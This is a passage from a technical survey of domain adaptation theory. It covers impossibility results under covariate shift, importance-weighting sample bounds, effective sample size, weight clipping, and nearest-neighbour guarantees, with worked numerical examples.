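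The theorem covers any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, not just thresholds. To see why, suppose a large number of points are divided at random between source and target. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of points, every disagreement region will probably contain about the same share of each half. The distance is then small, but the source labels do not constrain the target labels at all.

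*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) considers a much easier task, estimating only the average label over the target. This is also impossible here. The average is 1 in version 1 and 0 in version 2, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 in one of them.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had pointed out in 2006 that one can construct a labelling rule that agrees with some hypothesis on the source but is far from every hypothesis on the target. They believed that such cases would not occur in realistic problems if H was rich enough, because the rule is usually about equally simple on both domains. That may well be true of most applications, but it is an extra assumption about the labels that covariate shift does not imply.

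### Where weighting helps and where it hurts

The other theorem covers the case where the joint error is small but the distance is large, which weighting is supposed to handle. It builds on Examples 7 and 8 of the 2010 paper, given here for one choice of the paper's parameter.

Let the source be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the target uniform from 0.9 to 1. Inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all others have label 1. No threshold rule fits the source perfectly. The best one labels inputs below 0.7 as 1 and the rest as 0, so it is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, where the target lies. A cut-off at 1 labels everything 1 and is wrong on the fifth of the source between 0.7 and 0.9.

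In Example 7 the target has the same labels as the source, so every target label is 1. The importance weight is 10 on the last tenth and 0 elsewhere. Weighted ERM therefore uses only the last tenth and learns to output 1 there, while unweighted ERM learns a value near 0.7. Example 8 changes only the target labels, from 1 to 0.

| Cut-off | Chosen by | Source error | Target error, Example 7 | Target error, Example 8 |
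|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Unweighted ERM | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | Weighted ERM | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Examples 7 and 8 have the same source data, the same unlabelled target inputs and the same distance, 0.9. The joint error is 0.2 in Example 7 and 0.1 in Example 8. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that weighting can greatly reduce the error in one task and greatly increase it in another with the same data.

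However, Example 8 as printed is not an argument against weighting under covariate shift, because the labelling rule changes between source and target. Its target inputs have label 0, while source inputs at the same points have label 1. A user who could rely on covariate shift would know that Example 7 was the true case and would be right to use weights.

The proof of Theorem 1 repairs this by interleaving points in the last tenth, as in the twelve-point example. The source now gives probability there only to the odd points, all with label 1, and the target only to the even points. The even points all have label 1 in one version and label 0 in the other. No point belongs to both distributions, so both versions satisfy covariate shift. The joint error is still at most 0.2, and shrinking the special regions makes it as small as desired. As before, the learner gets the same data in both versions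 and its two target errors add up to 1. This proves:

**Covariate shift and a small joint error do not guarantee a low target error.** For every ε > 0, there is a pair of source distribution and target input distribution that is hard for every learner at all sample sizes. Whatever the learner and sample sizes, some labelling preserves covariate shift and keeps the joint error at or below ε, but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

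This theorem requires that, in some part of the input space, the regions that the hypotheses in H label 1 are nested inside one another, as they are for thresholds. Linear rules with boundaries through the origin also meet this condition.

The drawback of this repair is that the source and target no longer overlap. Every source point therefore has an exact importance weight of zero, which leaves importance-weighted ERM with no usable training data. A method that matches distributions only as far as H can distinguish them, or a kernel method with a width larger than the gaps, would still put its weight on the odd points in the last tenth, so it would succeed in one version and fail completely in the other.

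### Does a little overlap help?

Both proofs use distributions without overlap, so a natural objection is that the theorems only restate the need for overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the core of the argument as a "support mismatch impossibility". Whether overlap helps depends on whether the pair of distributions or the sample size is chosen first.

A condition suffices for adaptation, in the sense defined earlier, only if one learner's sample sizes work for every pair of distributions that meets it. To show that a condition does not suffice, it is enough to find, for each learner and each choice of sample sizes, one pair that meets it and makes the learner fail. The two theorems prove more, because they fix the source and the target inputs first and let only the target labels depend on the learner and the sample sizes. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore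 does not help, however much is collected.

Now add overlap to the twelve-point example. Give the six even points a total source probability of one in a million, with the same labels as in the target. The distance and the joint error change by at most a millionth. A sample of 10,000 source examples contains an even point with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

In the other 99% of cases, the learner has no information about the even points' labels, so the earlier argument applies. In at least one version, the learner still has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 49.5%.

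More data would eventually help here, unlike before. The learner would need about 15 million source examples, on average, to see every even point at least once, and could then remember the labels. But if the source probability were one in a trillion, that sample would be too small as well. For any sample size n, if the even points have a total source probability of 1/(100n), the learner has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough.

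In this example, the weight at every even point is a million. An upper limit on the weights would rule the example out, but a 2012 result (described in a later section) shows that even a limit of 2 is not enough when the learner has to infer the weights from samples.

### Adaptation that the theorems allow

The theorems do not imply that adaptation usually fails. Plain ERM succeeds in version 2 of the twelve-point example, and weighting succeeds in Example 7. A guarantee is also possible if both the distance and the joint error are small. With a joint error of 1% and a distance of 2%, plain ERM on a large source sample has a source error of at most about 1%, so its target error is at most about 4%.

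Ben-David and colleagues call small distance and small joint error necessary, and describe covariate shift as "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". This is right within their list of three assumptions, because covariate shift can't replace either of the others and is redundant given both. But small distance and small joint error may not be necessary under other assumptions. Suppose the source is uniform from 0 to 1, with label 0 on the left half and label 1 on the right half, and the target is uniform on the right half. For threshold rules, the distance and the joint error are both 1/2. A learner that knows the weights, 0 on the left and 2 on the right, can still learn the target easily by ignoring the left half. This relies on covariate shift, since it would fail if the labels on the right were different in the target. Covariate shift can therefore be very useful together with a further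 assumption, such as known weights with a low maximum.

The proofs also depend on the absence of target labels, since a single labelled target point would distinguish version 1 from version 2. They further depend on letting the labelling rule vary freely between neighbouring inputs. A user confident that nearby inputs tend to have the same label can rule out version 1, where the label changes at every step. Later sections cover guarantees based on this kind of smoothness, and learners that may decline to answer.

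### No test for covariate shift

The covariate shift assumption restricts the target labels only where source and target overlap, so both versions of the twelve-point example, which has no overlap, satisfy it. The restriction is strong where it applies, but the usual data are not enough to confirm that the assumption holds there.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a mixture of two normal distributions that fits both covariate shift and label shift. A medical test gives a simpler example. At one hospital, 10% of patients have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so 18% of results are positive, and half of the patients who test positive have the disease. At a second hospital, 50% of results are positive. A classifier diagnoses the disease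 in everyone who tests positive.

- Under covariate shift, a positive result means the same at both hospitals, so half of the positive patients at the second hospital are healthy. The classifier's error rate there is 25.6%.
- Under label shift, the test is still positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. The disease must then affect half of the patients at the second hospital, and the error rate is 10%.

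Unlimited records from the first hospital and unlimited test results from the second would fit both accounts equally well. A statistical test can detect that positive results have become more common, but not why. Garg and colleagues prove that the source distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one labelling rule for the target. Their method predicts accuracy from a model's confidence. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets, but they note that it must also fail on some shifts.

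*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that if a method's assumptions can't be checked, nobody can predict how well it will do on a given dataset. A few target labels may be enough to check them. If doctors at the second hospital properly examined 20 patients who had tested positive, they would expect to find the disease in about 10 of them under covariate shift and in about 18 under label shift. This works because the test has only two possible results. With images or long patient records, where inputs rarely repeat, the comparison also needs an assumption about how labels vary between similar inputs.

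## How many samples large weights cost (2010)

The impossibility theorems rely on target inputs with little or no source probability, whose importance weights are very large or undefined. A guarantee is possible if the user knows the weights and they are not too large. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), Cortes, Mansour and Mohri assumed w(x) was known and worked out how the number of samples needed depends on the weights.

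An experiment in which exact weights sometimes failed motivated them. The target was an even mixture of two round normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the source was a similar mixture centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points within the unit circle were positive and all others were negative, and the learner had to choose a line touching the circle. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted ERM soon found a good line. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples and varied widely over 40 runs.

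### Bounded weights

Write W for the largest weight and V for the source average of w². By the weighting identity, V is also the target average of w, so it is never more than W. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that the weighted loss lies between 0 and W. For a single predictor h, Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted error on n source examples differs from R_T(h) by at most

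W · √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

By this bound, a largest weight of 5 multiplies the data requirement by 25. That is too pessimistic if few examples have weights near the maximum. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the maximum, and for a finite class of |H| predictors it gives

R_T(h) ≤ weighted error of h + 2W·K/(3n) + √(2V·K/n), with K = log|H| + log(1/δ),

for every h in H at once. The largest weight now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, and the main term depends on V.

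In the example with groups A and B, W is 5 and V is 2.78. With 1,000 examples, two classifiers and δ = 5%, the two extra terms add up to 15.6 percentage points, compared with 8.8 without the shift. With the shift, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality would give 21.5.

The logarithm of V is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between target and source. The divergence of order k is log(source average of w^k)/(k − 1), which never decreases as k increases. It approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the target from the source as k approaches 1, and log W as k grows, so KL ≤ log V ≤ log W.

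Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the case where H contains a predictor that is wrong everywhere and the variance of the weights is at least W²/n. With at least a small fixed probability (about 0.1%), the weighted error of some predictor in H then differs from its target risk by at least √((V − 1)/(4n)). The accuracy of the weighted error therefore does depend on V, but the bound does not rule out better algorithms. Its proof uses the predictor that is always wrong, whose weighted error is the average weight in the sample. No learner would choose that predictor, and dividing by the total weight would correct its estimate exactly.

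### Weights without an upper limit

Many mild shifts have unbounded weights. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". Its example has a standard normal source and a normal target with mean 0.05 and variance 1. The two are almost identical, but w(x) grows without limit as x increases. Yet V is only 1.0025, because the huge weights occur where both distributions have almost no probability.

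For such cases, the main theorem of the 2010 paper requires only that V be finite. Let p be the pseudo-dimension of the losses, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ weighted error of h + 2^(5/4) · √V · [(p·log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

The proof turns an average of unbounded quantities into a set of yes-or-no questions:

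1. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that it exceeds t.
2. "The weighted loss of h exceeds t" is a yes-or-no property of an example. Standard theory therefore bounds the gap between its frequency in the sample and its probability, for all h and t at once. The gap is smaller for rarer events.
3. Integrating these gaps over t gives a finite total, because a finite V limits how often very large weighted losses occur.

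Multiplying the losses by positive weights does not increase the pseudo-dimension, since it only rescales the threshold at each input.

The exponent 3/8 is worse than the usual 1/2 only because the proof simplifies a logarithmic factor. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) keeps the factor and gets a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithms. To keep the bound fixed as V grows, the sample has to grow like V^(4/3) under the 2010 theorem but only like V under the later one. V = 14.9 therefore requires 37 times as much data as V = 1 under the 2010 theorem, and 15 times as much under the later one. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) further refines the results for unbounded losses with bounds that depend on the distribution.

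The 2013 paper also covers the case where V is infinite, as long as the source average of w^k is finite for some k between 1 and 2. The bound then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−(k−1)/k). In the failed experiment, where the source was 0.3 times as wide as the target, k must be below 1.1, so the bound shrinks more slowly than n^(−0.09). Halving it would take more than 2,000 times as much data.

### Effective sample size

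A simple calculation shows what a weighted sample is worth. Suppose that the losses have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights. Normalize the weights by dividing the weighted sum of losses by the total weight instead of by n. For given weights, the variance of this estimate is

s² · Σ w(x_i)² / (Σ w(x_i))².

An unweighted average of k target losses has variance s²/k. The two are equal when

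k = (Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)²,

which is the effective sample size. In a large sample, the weights average about 1 and their squares average about V, so k is about n/V. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove this limit and point out that the same quantity, n/V, governs the bounds of Cortes and colleagues.

In the two-group example, the formula counts 1,000 source examples as 1,000/2.78 = 360 target examples. This is right for classifier 2, which errs equally often in both groups. But classifier 1 makes most of its errors in B, where the weights are large, so its normalized error estimate is only as accurate as one from about 250 target examples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula rests on so many approximations that it's hard to defend even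 as a rough estimate. The formula is most useful as a warning when its result is very small.

### Normal distributions

For normal distributions, V has a closed form. If the standard deviations are σ_S and σ_T and the means differ by m, then

V = σ_S² / (σ_T · √(2σ_S² − σ_T²)) · exp(m² / (2σ_S² − σ_T²)),

provided that σ_S² is more than half of σ_T². Otherwise V is infinite.

With equal unit variances, this reduces to exp(m²). A shift of 0.3 gives 1.09, so about 9% more data is needed. But when the variables are independent, their values of V multiply. If each of 100 variables shifts by 0.3, V is exp(9), or about 8,100, and 10,000 source examples are about as useful as one target example.

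Maia Polo and Vicente tested the effect on decision trees. They shifted every variable but let the label depend only on the first. Even with a million training examples and exact weights, the trees' predictions got worse as the researchers added irrelevant variables.

With equal means, the weights are unbounded whenever the source is narrower than the target. V is still only 1.59 at a source-to-target width ratio of 0.75, but it becomes infinite when the ratio falls to 0.71, which lies between the ratios in the successful and failed experiments of Cortes and colleagues. Even a finite V can be very large. If the target has standard deviation 1, the source has standard deviation 0.75, and their means differ by 1, V is about 4,700.

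Their extreme case has a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10, both centred at 0, so the source covers only the middle of the target. Among 10,000 source inputs, the one furthest from the centre is typically at a distance of about 4, and 69% of target inputs lie further out. The few most extreme source inputs have to represent all of these. The largest weight in the sample grows like n^0.99, where n is the number of source inputs, so collecting more data hardly reduces its influence.

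The formula gives a V of about 14.9 for the regression simulation that Sugiyama and colleagues used to test IWCV. The 150 training examples were therefore worth only about 10, but weighting still greatly reduced the error.

### Does the second moment overstate the cost?

V is an average over all possible samples, including rare ones with a gigantic weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, ask instead how many examples make the estimate of one target average accurate with high probability. Their answer is about exp(KL). If n = exp(KL + t), the expected absolute error in estimating the target average of a function f is at most

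(e^(−t/4) + 2·√P_T(log w(x) > KL + t/2)) · √(target average of f²).

If n is well below exp(KL), the average weight in the sample is unlikely to be close to 1, its correct value. The threshold is sharp only if log w(x) varies little around its average under the target distribution, which is KL.

| Source and target | exp(KL) | V | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
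| Regression simulation | 10 | 14.9 | 29 |
| 100 normal variables, each shifted by 0.3 | 90 | 8,100 | none |
| 100 coin tosses, chance of heads raised from 50% to 70% | 3,700 | 2.8 million | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Equal means, source 0.75 times as wide | 1.1 | 1.6 | none |
| Equal means, source 0.3 times as wide | 47 | infinite | none |

The coin-toss example comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis. A user who relied on the variance would draw about 750 times as many samples as needed, although the figure of 3,700 is uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way.

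In the example with 100 shifted variables, n/V is about 1.2 for a sample of 10,000. The effective sample size computed from the weights in a typical sample is much larger, roughly 40, because most samples lack the huge weights that dominate V. Even 40 examples are very few for fitting a model with 100 variables.

Relying on exp(KL) alone is misleading in the last row, where log w(x) varies far too much for the threshold of 47 to be meaningful. About 5% of target inputs lie in a region that contains only one source input in 15 billion. The theorem also concerns a single fixed function, whereas a learner needs accurate estimates for many predictors at once.

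*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the importance sampling estimate has infinite mean squared error but the KL divergence is finite, so the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis still applies. It also notes that the first term of their error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4). For estimating the probability of a rare event, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between Chatterjee and Diaconis's necessary and sufficient conditions.

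Checks computed from the sample are not always reliable. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, even when the actual error was large. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is small, for example below 1%. They also describe a case where this check fails. It fails again for group C, which makes up a millionth of the source. A typical sample of 1,000 contains nothing from C, so the largest share is 0.5% and the computed effective sample size is 360, although n/V is 0.025. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, and normalizing the weights removes that sign.

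### Overlap with many variables

The growth of V in the normal example reflects a general limit. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied it for medical and social research that compares treated with untreated people, but the mathematics is the same for source and target. Consider a feature g(x) with standard deviation s under the source. By the weighting identity, its average changes between source and target by

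source average of (w(x) − 1) · (g(x) − source average of g).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to s·√(V − 1). If the variables are independent with variance 1, any weighted sum of them whose squared coefficients add up to 1 has s = 1. The source and target means are therefore at most √(V − 1) apart, however many variables there are.

If all weights lie between 1/9 and 9, then V is at most 8.1 and the means are at most 2.67 apart. If that difference is spread evenly over 100 variables, each can shift by at most 0.27, which rules out the example with shifts of 0.3. With 10,000 variables, the limit is 0.027 each.

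The same limits on the weights mean that no classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs with more than 90% accuracy in an evenly mixed pool, which users can check on their own data. In the 2006 part-of-speech experiment, the distance of 0.90 between newspaper and biomedical text corresponds to an accuracy of 95%, so some weights must be above 19 or below 1/19.

Adding variables therefore has opposite effects on the two assumptions behind weighting. A longer patient record makes it more plausible that the record determines the risk of disease in the same way at both hospitals, but also makes the two hospitals' patients easier to tell apart. D'Amour and colleagues describe exceptions. If the difference between source and target depends on only a few variables, such as age, overlap in those variables is enough. Strongly correlated variables also allow larger differences in means, because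 a few underlying factors account for most of the variation.

Researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, or discarding the regions where one group is rare. This changes the target to the remaining part of the population, which can be small. If a classifier separates an evenly mixed pool with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the pool can have weights between 1/9 and 9.

### Clipping, flattening and normalizing

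Most remedies replace w(x) with a tamer function u(x). Cortes and colleagues extend their bound to any positive u. The source average of u² then takes over the role of V, but the weighted error acquires a bias. It falls short of the target risk by

source average of (w(x) − u(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y).

If the weights are clipped at a cap θ, so that u(x) = min(w(x), θ), this bias always makes the risk look lower than it is. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the target probability of the region where w(x) exceeds θ. The table shows the effect in the two-group example, with the effective sample size for 1,000 examples.

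| Weights | On A | On B | Weighted error, classifier 1 | Weighted error, classifier 2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 8.5% | 12.0% | 1,000 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 953 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 723 |
| Flattened, α = 1/2 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 12.3% | 10.7% | 800 |
| Full | 0.56 | 5 | 22.5% | 12.0% | 360 |

Clipping the weights at 2 doubles the effective sample size and still favours the right classifier, but any cap below 1.25 favours the wrong one. Clipping also did harm in Cortes and colleagues' own experiment at a width ratio of 0.75, where capping the largest 1% of the weights made the results worse and capping fewer changed nothing. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they are estimation errors.

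Their own remedy worked better there. It sorts the source examples by weight, divides them into groups, and gives each example its group's average weight. The method ranges from no weighting, with a single group, to full weighting, with one example per group. When ten-fold cross-validation chose the number of groups, the error fell faster than with the exact weights.

For normal distributions with equal variances, flattening the weights by raising them to the power α is like moving the target only a fraction α of the way from the source. The factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size falls from exp(m²) to exp(α²m²). For the 100 shifted variables with α = 1/2, this factor is 9.5 instead of 8,100, so 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of about 1,050. But the learner then fits a population halfway between source and target.

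Normalizing has a much smaller bias, which shrinks like 1/n when the weights are well behaved. For classifier 1 with 1,000 examples, the bias is about 0.04 percentage points, and normalizing reduces the standard deviation from 3.1 points to 2.6. Normalizing divides every predictor's weighted loss by the same number, so it cannot change which predictor looks best. It also doesn't solve the problem of a severe shift. If the source and target are far enough apart relative to the sample size, all the raw weights are probably close to zero, so the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite are both close to zero. Normalizing makes the two probabilities add up to 1, but Cortes and colleagues note that a single example then tends to dominate the total.

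### Using fewer variables

Another approach is to compute the weights from fewer variables. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that dropping variables never increases V, as long as the choice of variables does not depend on the data being weighted. If the label depends only on the first of the 100 shifted variables, computing the weights from that variable alone reduces V from 8,100 to 1.09.

They also tested this on ten public datasets, adding random noise variables to most of them to bring the total to 32. Selecting the variables most informative about the label before weighting gave lower errors than weighting with all the variables, even when weighting with all of them used the exact weights. The design favoured selection, since much of what it removed was noise, and they kept only the simulated shifts that most harmed unweighted trees.

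*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives risk bounds for weights computed from a learned summary of the input. The bounds assume that the summary keeps everything relevant to the label, because dropping information that affects the label can break the covariate shift assumption, as with the learned features in DEV.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies a method that keeps all the variables but applies the estimated weights only to the residuals, which are the differences between the labels and a preliminary predictor's output. If the preliminary predictor is accurate, the residuals average close to zero at every input, so errors in the weights have little effect. Large weights still amplify the noise in the residuals.

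## Why a bounded density ratio is still not enough (2012)

The bounds for known weights suggest that a shift is fairly harmless if no weight is large. If the largest weight is 2, for example, a set of source examples is worth at least about half as many target examples. These bounds don't apply when the user has to infer the weights from samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of samples needed can then be enormous, even if the problem is otherwise about as easy as possible.

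### The theorem

Suppose the input space X has a finite number of points, |X|. The learner receives s labelled source examples and t unlabelled target inputs, and can rely on three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds, and each point has a fixed label.
- Every point's source probability is at least half its target probability. The weight ratio C is then at least 1/2, and no weight exceeds 2.
- The hypothesis class H contains only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them makes no errors on the target.

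This class has VC dimension 1, and one labelled target example would be enough to choose between its two members. The H-delta-H distance is zero because the two predictors disagree everywhere, so the region where they disagree has probability 1 under both distributions.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the theorem in this form. For any ε and δ that add up to less than 1/2, no algorithm achieves a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every such problem if

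s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|).

With ε = δ = 1/8, the right-hand side is √(|X|/2). There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the learner would need at least 2^391.5 of them, or about 7 × 10^117. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, proves a version with a slightly different constant, which gives 2^391.7. Real collections of images are unlikely to be this hard, but the three assumptions alone do not rule it out.

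### A point that occurs in both samples

In one hard problem, X is split at random into two halves, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1. The source is uniform over all of X, and the target is uniform over one of the halves. The weight is therefore 2 on the target's half and 0 on the other. The learner only has to determine whether the target's half is labeled 0 or 1.

The learner receives unlabeled inputs from the target's half and labeled source examples, with no indication of which source examples lie in that half. To connect the labels to the target's half, it needs a point that occurs in both samples. A given source example and target input coincide with probability 1/|X|, so the chance of at least one match among s source examples and t target inputs is at most st/|X|. If X has a million points, 100 source examples and 100 target inputs produce a match at most 1% of the time. Without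 a match, the data fit both answers almost equally well, and the learner has to guess.

The square root in the theorem comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Although there are 365 days in a year, the chance that two of 23 people share a birthday is about one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Here, any source example could match any target input, so the number of possible matches is the product of the two sample sizes. In a domain of a million points, about 1,200 source examples and 1,200 target inputs would be enough for ε = δ = 1/8.

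The formula comes from bounding the probability that the learner mislabels a fresh target input. If the learner meets its guarantee, this probability is at most ε + δ, because the sample is misleading with probability at most δ, and otherwise the predictor errs with probability at most ε. Now let k = s + t. The probability of a match is below k²/|X|, and without a match the learner is wrong half the time. The learner therefore mislabels the fresh input with probability at least about ½(1 − k²/|X|), which exceeds ε + δ whenever k is below the theorem's threshold.

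Urner makes the argument exact with a puzzle called the Left/Right problem. A solver gets a sample from each of two distributions, plus a third sample from one of them, and has to say which one it came from. Any domain adaptation algorithm can be used to solve the puzzle:

1. Give the first sample label 0 and the second label 1, and mix them at random to form the source sample.
2. Hold back one point of the third sample and use the rest as unlabelled target inputs.
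3. Run the algorithm and see which label it predicts for the held-back point.

If the two distributions are uniform over complementary halves of X and no point occurs twice, the three samples give no information about the answer. An algorithm that beat the lower bound would therefore solve a problem that no algorithm can solve with so few samples.

### The price of learning the weights

The same problem is trivial for a learner that knows the weights. Half of all source examples have weight 2, and the label of any one of them is enough to solve the problem. A sample of seven source examples contains at least one of these with probability above 99%, whatever the size of X. The theorem therefore does not contradict the positive results of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, which assume the weights are known.

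Their paper refers to an earlier analysis, from 2008, for how estimating the weights affects learning. Urner points out that this analysis assumes every point in the source sample also occurs in the target sample. Two independent samples from a large space rarely meet that condition.

Estimators such as KLIEP and uLSIF would not help, because the weights in the hard example jump between 0 and 2 without a pattern. A smooth estimate would be close to 1 everywhere and leave the learner with equal numbers of 0 and 1 labels. The theorem also covers algorithms that never estimate weights.

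The 2010 theorems of Ben-David and colleagues relied on target regions that the source missed. Here the source assigns every region at least half the probability that the target does, so poor coverage cannot explain the failure.

### A class that fits the source

In the hard example, the predictor that is perfect on the target is wrong on half of the source, so the joint error is 1/2. The problem becomes much easier if the user knows a class of small VC dimension that contains a perfect predictor for the source.

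Take any predictor h, and let E be the region where it is wrong. Under covariate shift with fixed labels, this region is the same for both distributions. The source probability of E is at least C times its target probability, so

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h)/C.

If C = 1/2 and the user wants a target error of at most 5%, a source error of 2.5% is enough. ERM needs about twice as many labelled examples to reach 2.5% as to reach 5%, and it needs no target data. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) similarly proves that a bounded density ratio keeps an efficiently PAC-learnable problem learnable with polynomially many samples, though it warns that the shift could easily require orders of magnitude more data. The original form of PAC learning assumes that the class contains the true labelling rule, but in the hard example it does not.

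A class that fits only the target is far less informative, even though the user cares about the target. In the hard example, a class guaranteed to fit the source would have to contain every split of X into two equal halves. Its VC dimension would be |X|/2, so learning the source alone would require a very large sample.

The inequality is also of little use if no predictor in the class is nearly perfect on the source. If C = 1/2 and the lowest source error in the class is 10%, the inequality cannot guarantee a target error below 20%, even if some predictor in the class is perfect on the target.

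This argument does not need C to hold at every point. If the class contains the true labelling rule, the ratio matters only for regions where two hypotheses disagree. Urner shows that unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the ratio over a family of regions with finite VC dimension, as long as regions with very little target probability are ignored. For example, suppose the samples give every region's probability to within one percentage point, and one region's estimated probability is 10% under the target and 5% under the source. The region's true source-to-target ratio is then at least 0.04/0.11, or about 0.36. The lower bound on sample size implies that no comparable method can estimate the weight at every point from samples of moderate size.

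### Margins and a large unlabelled sample

A user who knows only a class that fits the target can still manage with few labels if unlabelled target inputs are plentiful and the labels have a margin. Suppose the inputs lie in a cube of side 1 with d dimensions. A margin of γ means that within any ball of radius γ that has target probability, all points have the same label, and the perfect target predictor in H also gives them all one label. Ben-David and Urner's algorithm has three steps:

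1. Divide the cube into boxes of side γ/√d, so that no two points in the same box are more than γ apart.
2. Discard every source example whose box contains no target input.
3. Run ERM over H on the remaining source examples.

Step 2 removes the source examples that could make ERM choose a predictor with a high target error. Each remaining example shares a box with a target input, so the margin ensures that the perfect target predictor labels it correctly. A predictor with a high target error will probably get at least one remaining example wrong, in which case ERM will not choose it. The method is a crude form of importance weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

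If v is the VC dimension of H, the algorithm needs a labelled sample of order v/(C²ε), up to logarithmic factors. (C must hold here for the part of any disagreement region that lies in a single box.) The dimension of the space affects mainly the unlabelled sample. With B = (√d/γ)^d boxes, a sufficient size is

t = (2B/ε) · log(3B/δ).

For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 38,000 target inputs in two dimensions. In ten dimensions there are 10^15 boxes, and it gives about 8 × 10^17 inputs.

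A variant for finite spaces needs no margin. It keeps only the source examples whose exact input also occurs in the target sample, and uses a target sample of order |X| log|X|. Ben-David and Urner describe their upper bounds as almost matching the lower bound, although the lower bound is of order √|X|, which is much smaller than |X|. The bounds are closer when labels are scarce, because a match in the hard example becomes likely only when st is about as large as |X|. With a fixed number of labelled examples, the target sample therefore has to grow in proportion to |X|.

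### Smooth labels and nearest neighbours

Another way to restore a guarantee is to assume that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. *Domain Adaptation—Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?* (Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner, 2012) studies the nearest-neighbour rule under this assumption. The rule gives each target input the label of the closest source example, and it uses no target data in training and no hypothesis class.

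The strict version of the assumption is that the labelling rule is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the probability of label 1 differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. If each input has a fixed label, inputs with different labels must then be at least 1/L apart. Ben-David calls this unrealistically optimistic because the data would have to form well-separated clusters with one label each.

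Probabilistic Lipschitzness allows exceptions but limits their probability. When labels are fixed, an input is an exception if an oppositely labelled point lies within distance r of it. The target probability of such inputs must be at most φ(r), where φ is a function that describes the problem. For example, if the target is uniform over a unit square and a vertical line through the middle separates the labels, then φ(r) = 2r. If few target inputs lie near the boundary, φ(r) is smaller. When labels are random, an input is an exception if its probability of label 1 differs from another point's by more than their distance divided by r.

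The proof for fixed labels divides the unit cube into boxes of side γ. A target input can get the wrong label in two ways:

- Its box contains a source example, so its nearest neighbour is at most γ√d away, but the neighbour has the opposite label. This has probability at most φ(γ√d).
- Its box contains no source example. With m source examples and 1/γ^d boxes, the empty boxes have an expected source probability of at most 1/(e·m·γ^d), where e is 2.718. Their expected target probability is at most 1/C times that.

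The expected target error is therefore at most φ(γ√d) + 1/(C·e·m·γ^d). The bound C has to hold only for boxes, and users can check this on unlabelled samples as described above.

For labels that involve chance, let R* be the lowest target error that any predictor can attain. The theorem then says that, for every r above zero,

expected target error ≤ 2R* + φ(r) + 4√d / (C · r · m^(1/(d+1))).

The factor of 2 also appears without a shift, because the nearest neighbour's own label may be an unlucky draw.

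The last term gives the price of the shift. With m examples from the target itself, C is 1. A source sample of size m′ gives the same bound if C · m′^(1/(d+1)) = m^(1/(d+1)), which means

m′ = m / C^(d+1).

For C = 1/2 and d = 10, this is 2^11 = 2,048 times as many examples. (The 2012 paper prints the factor upside down, which would mean that a worse source needs less data.)

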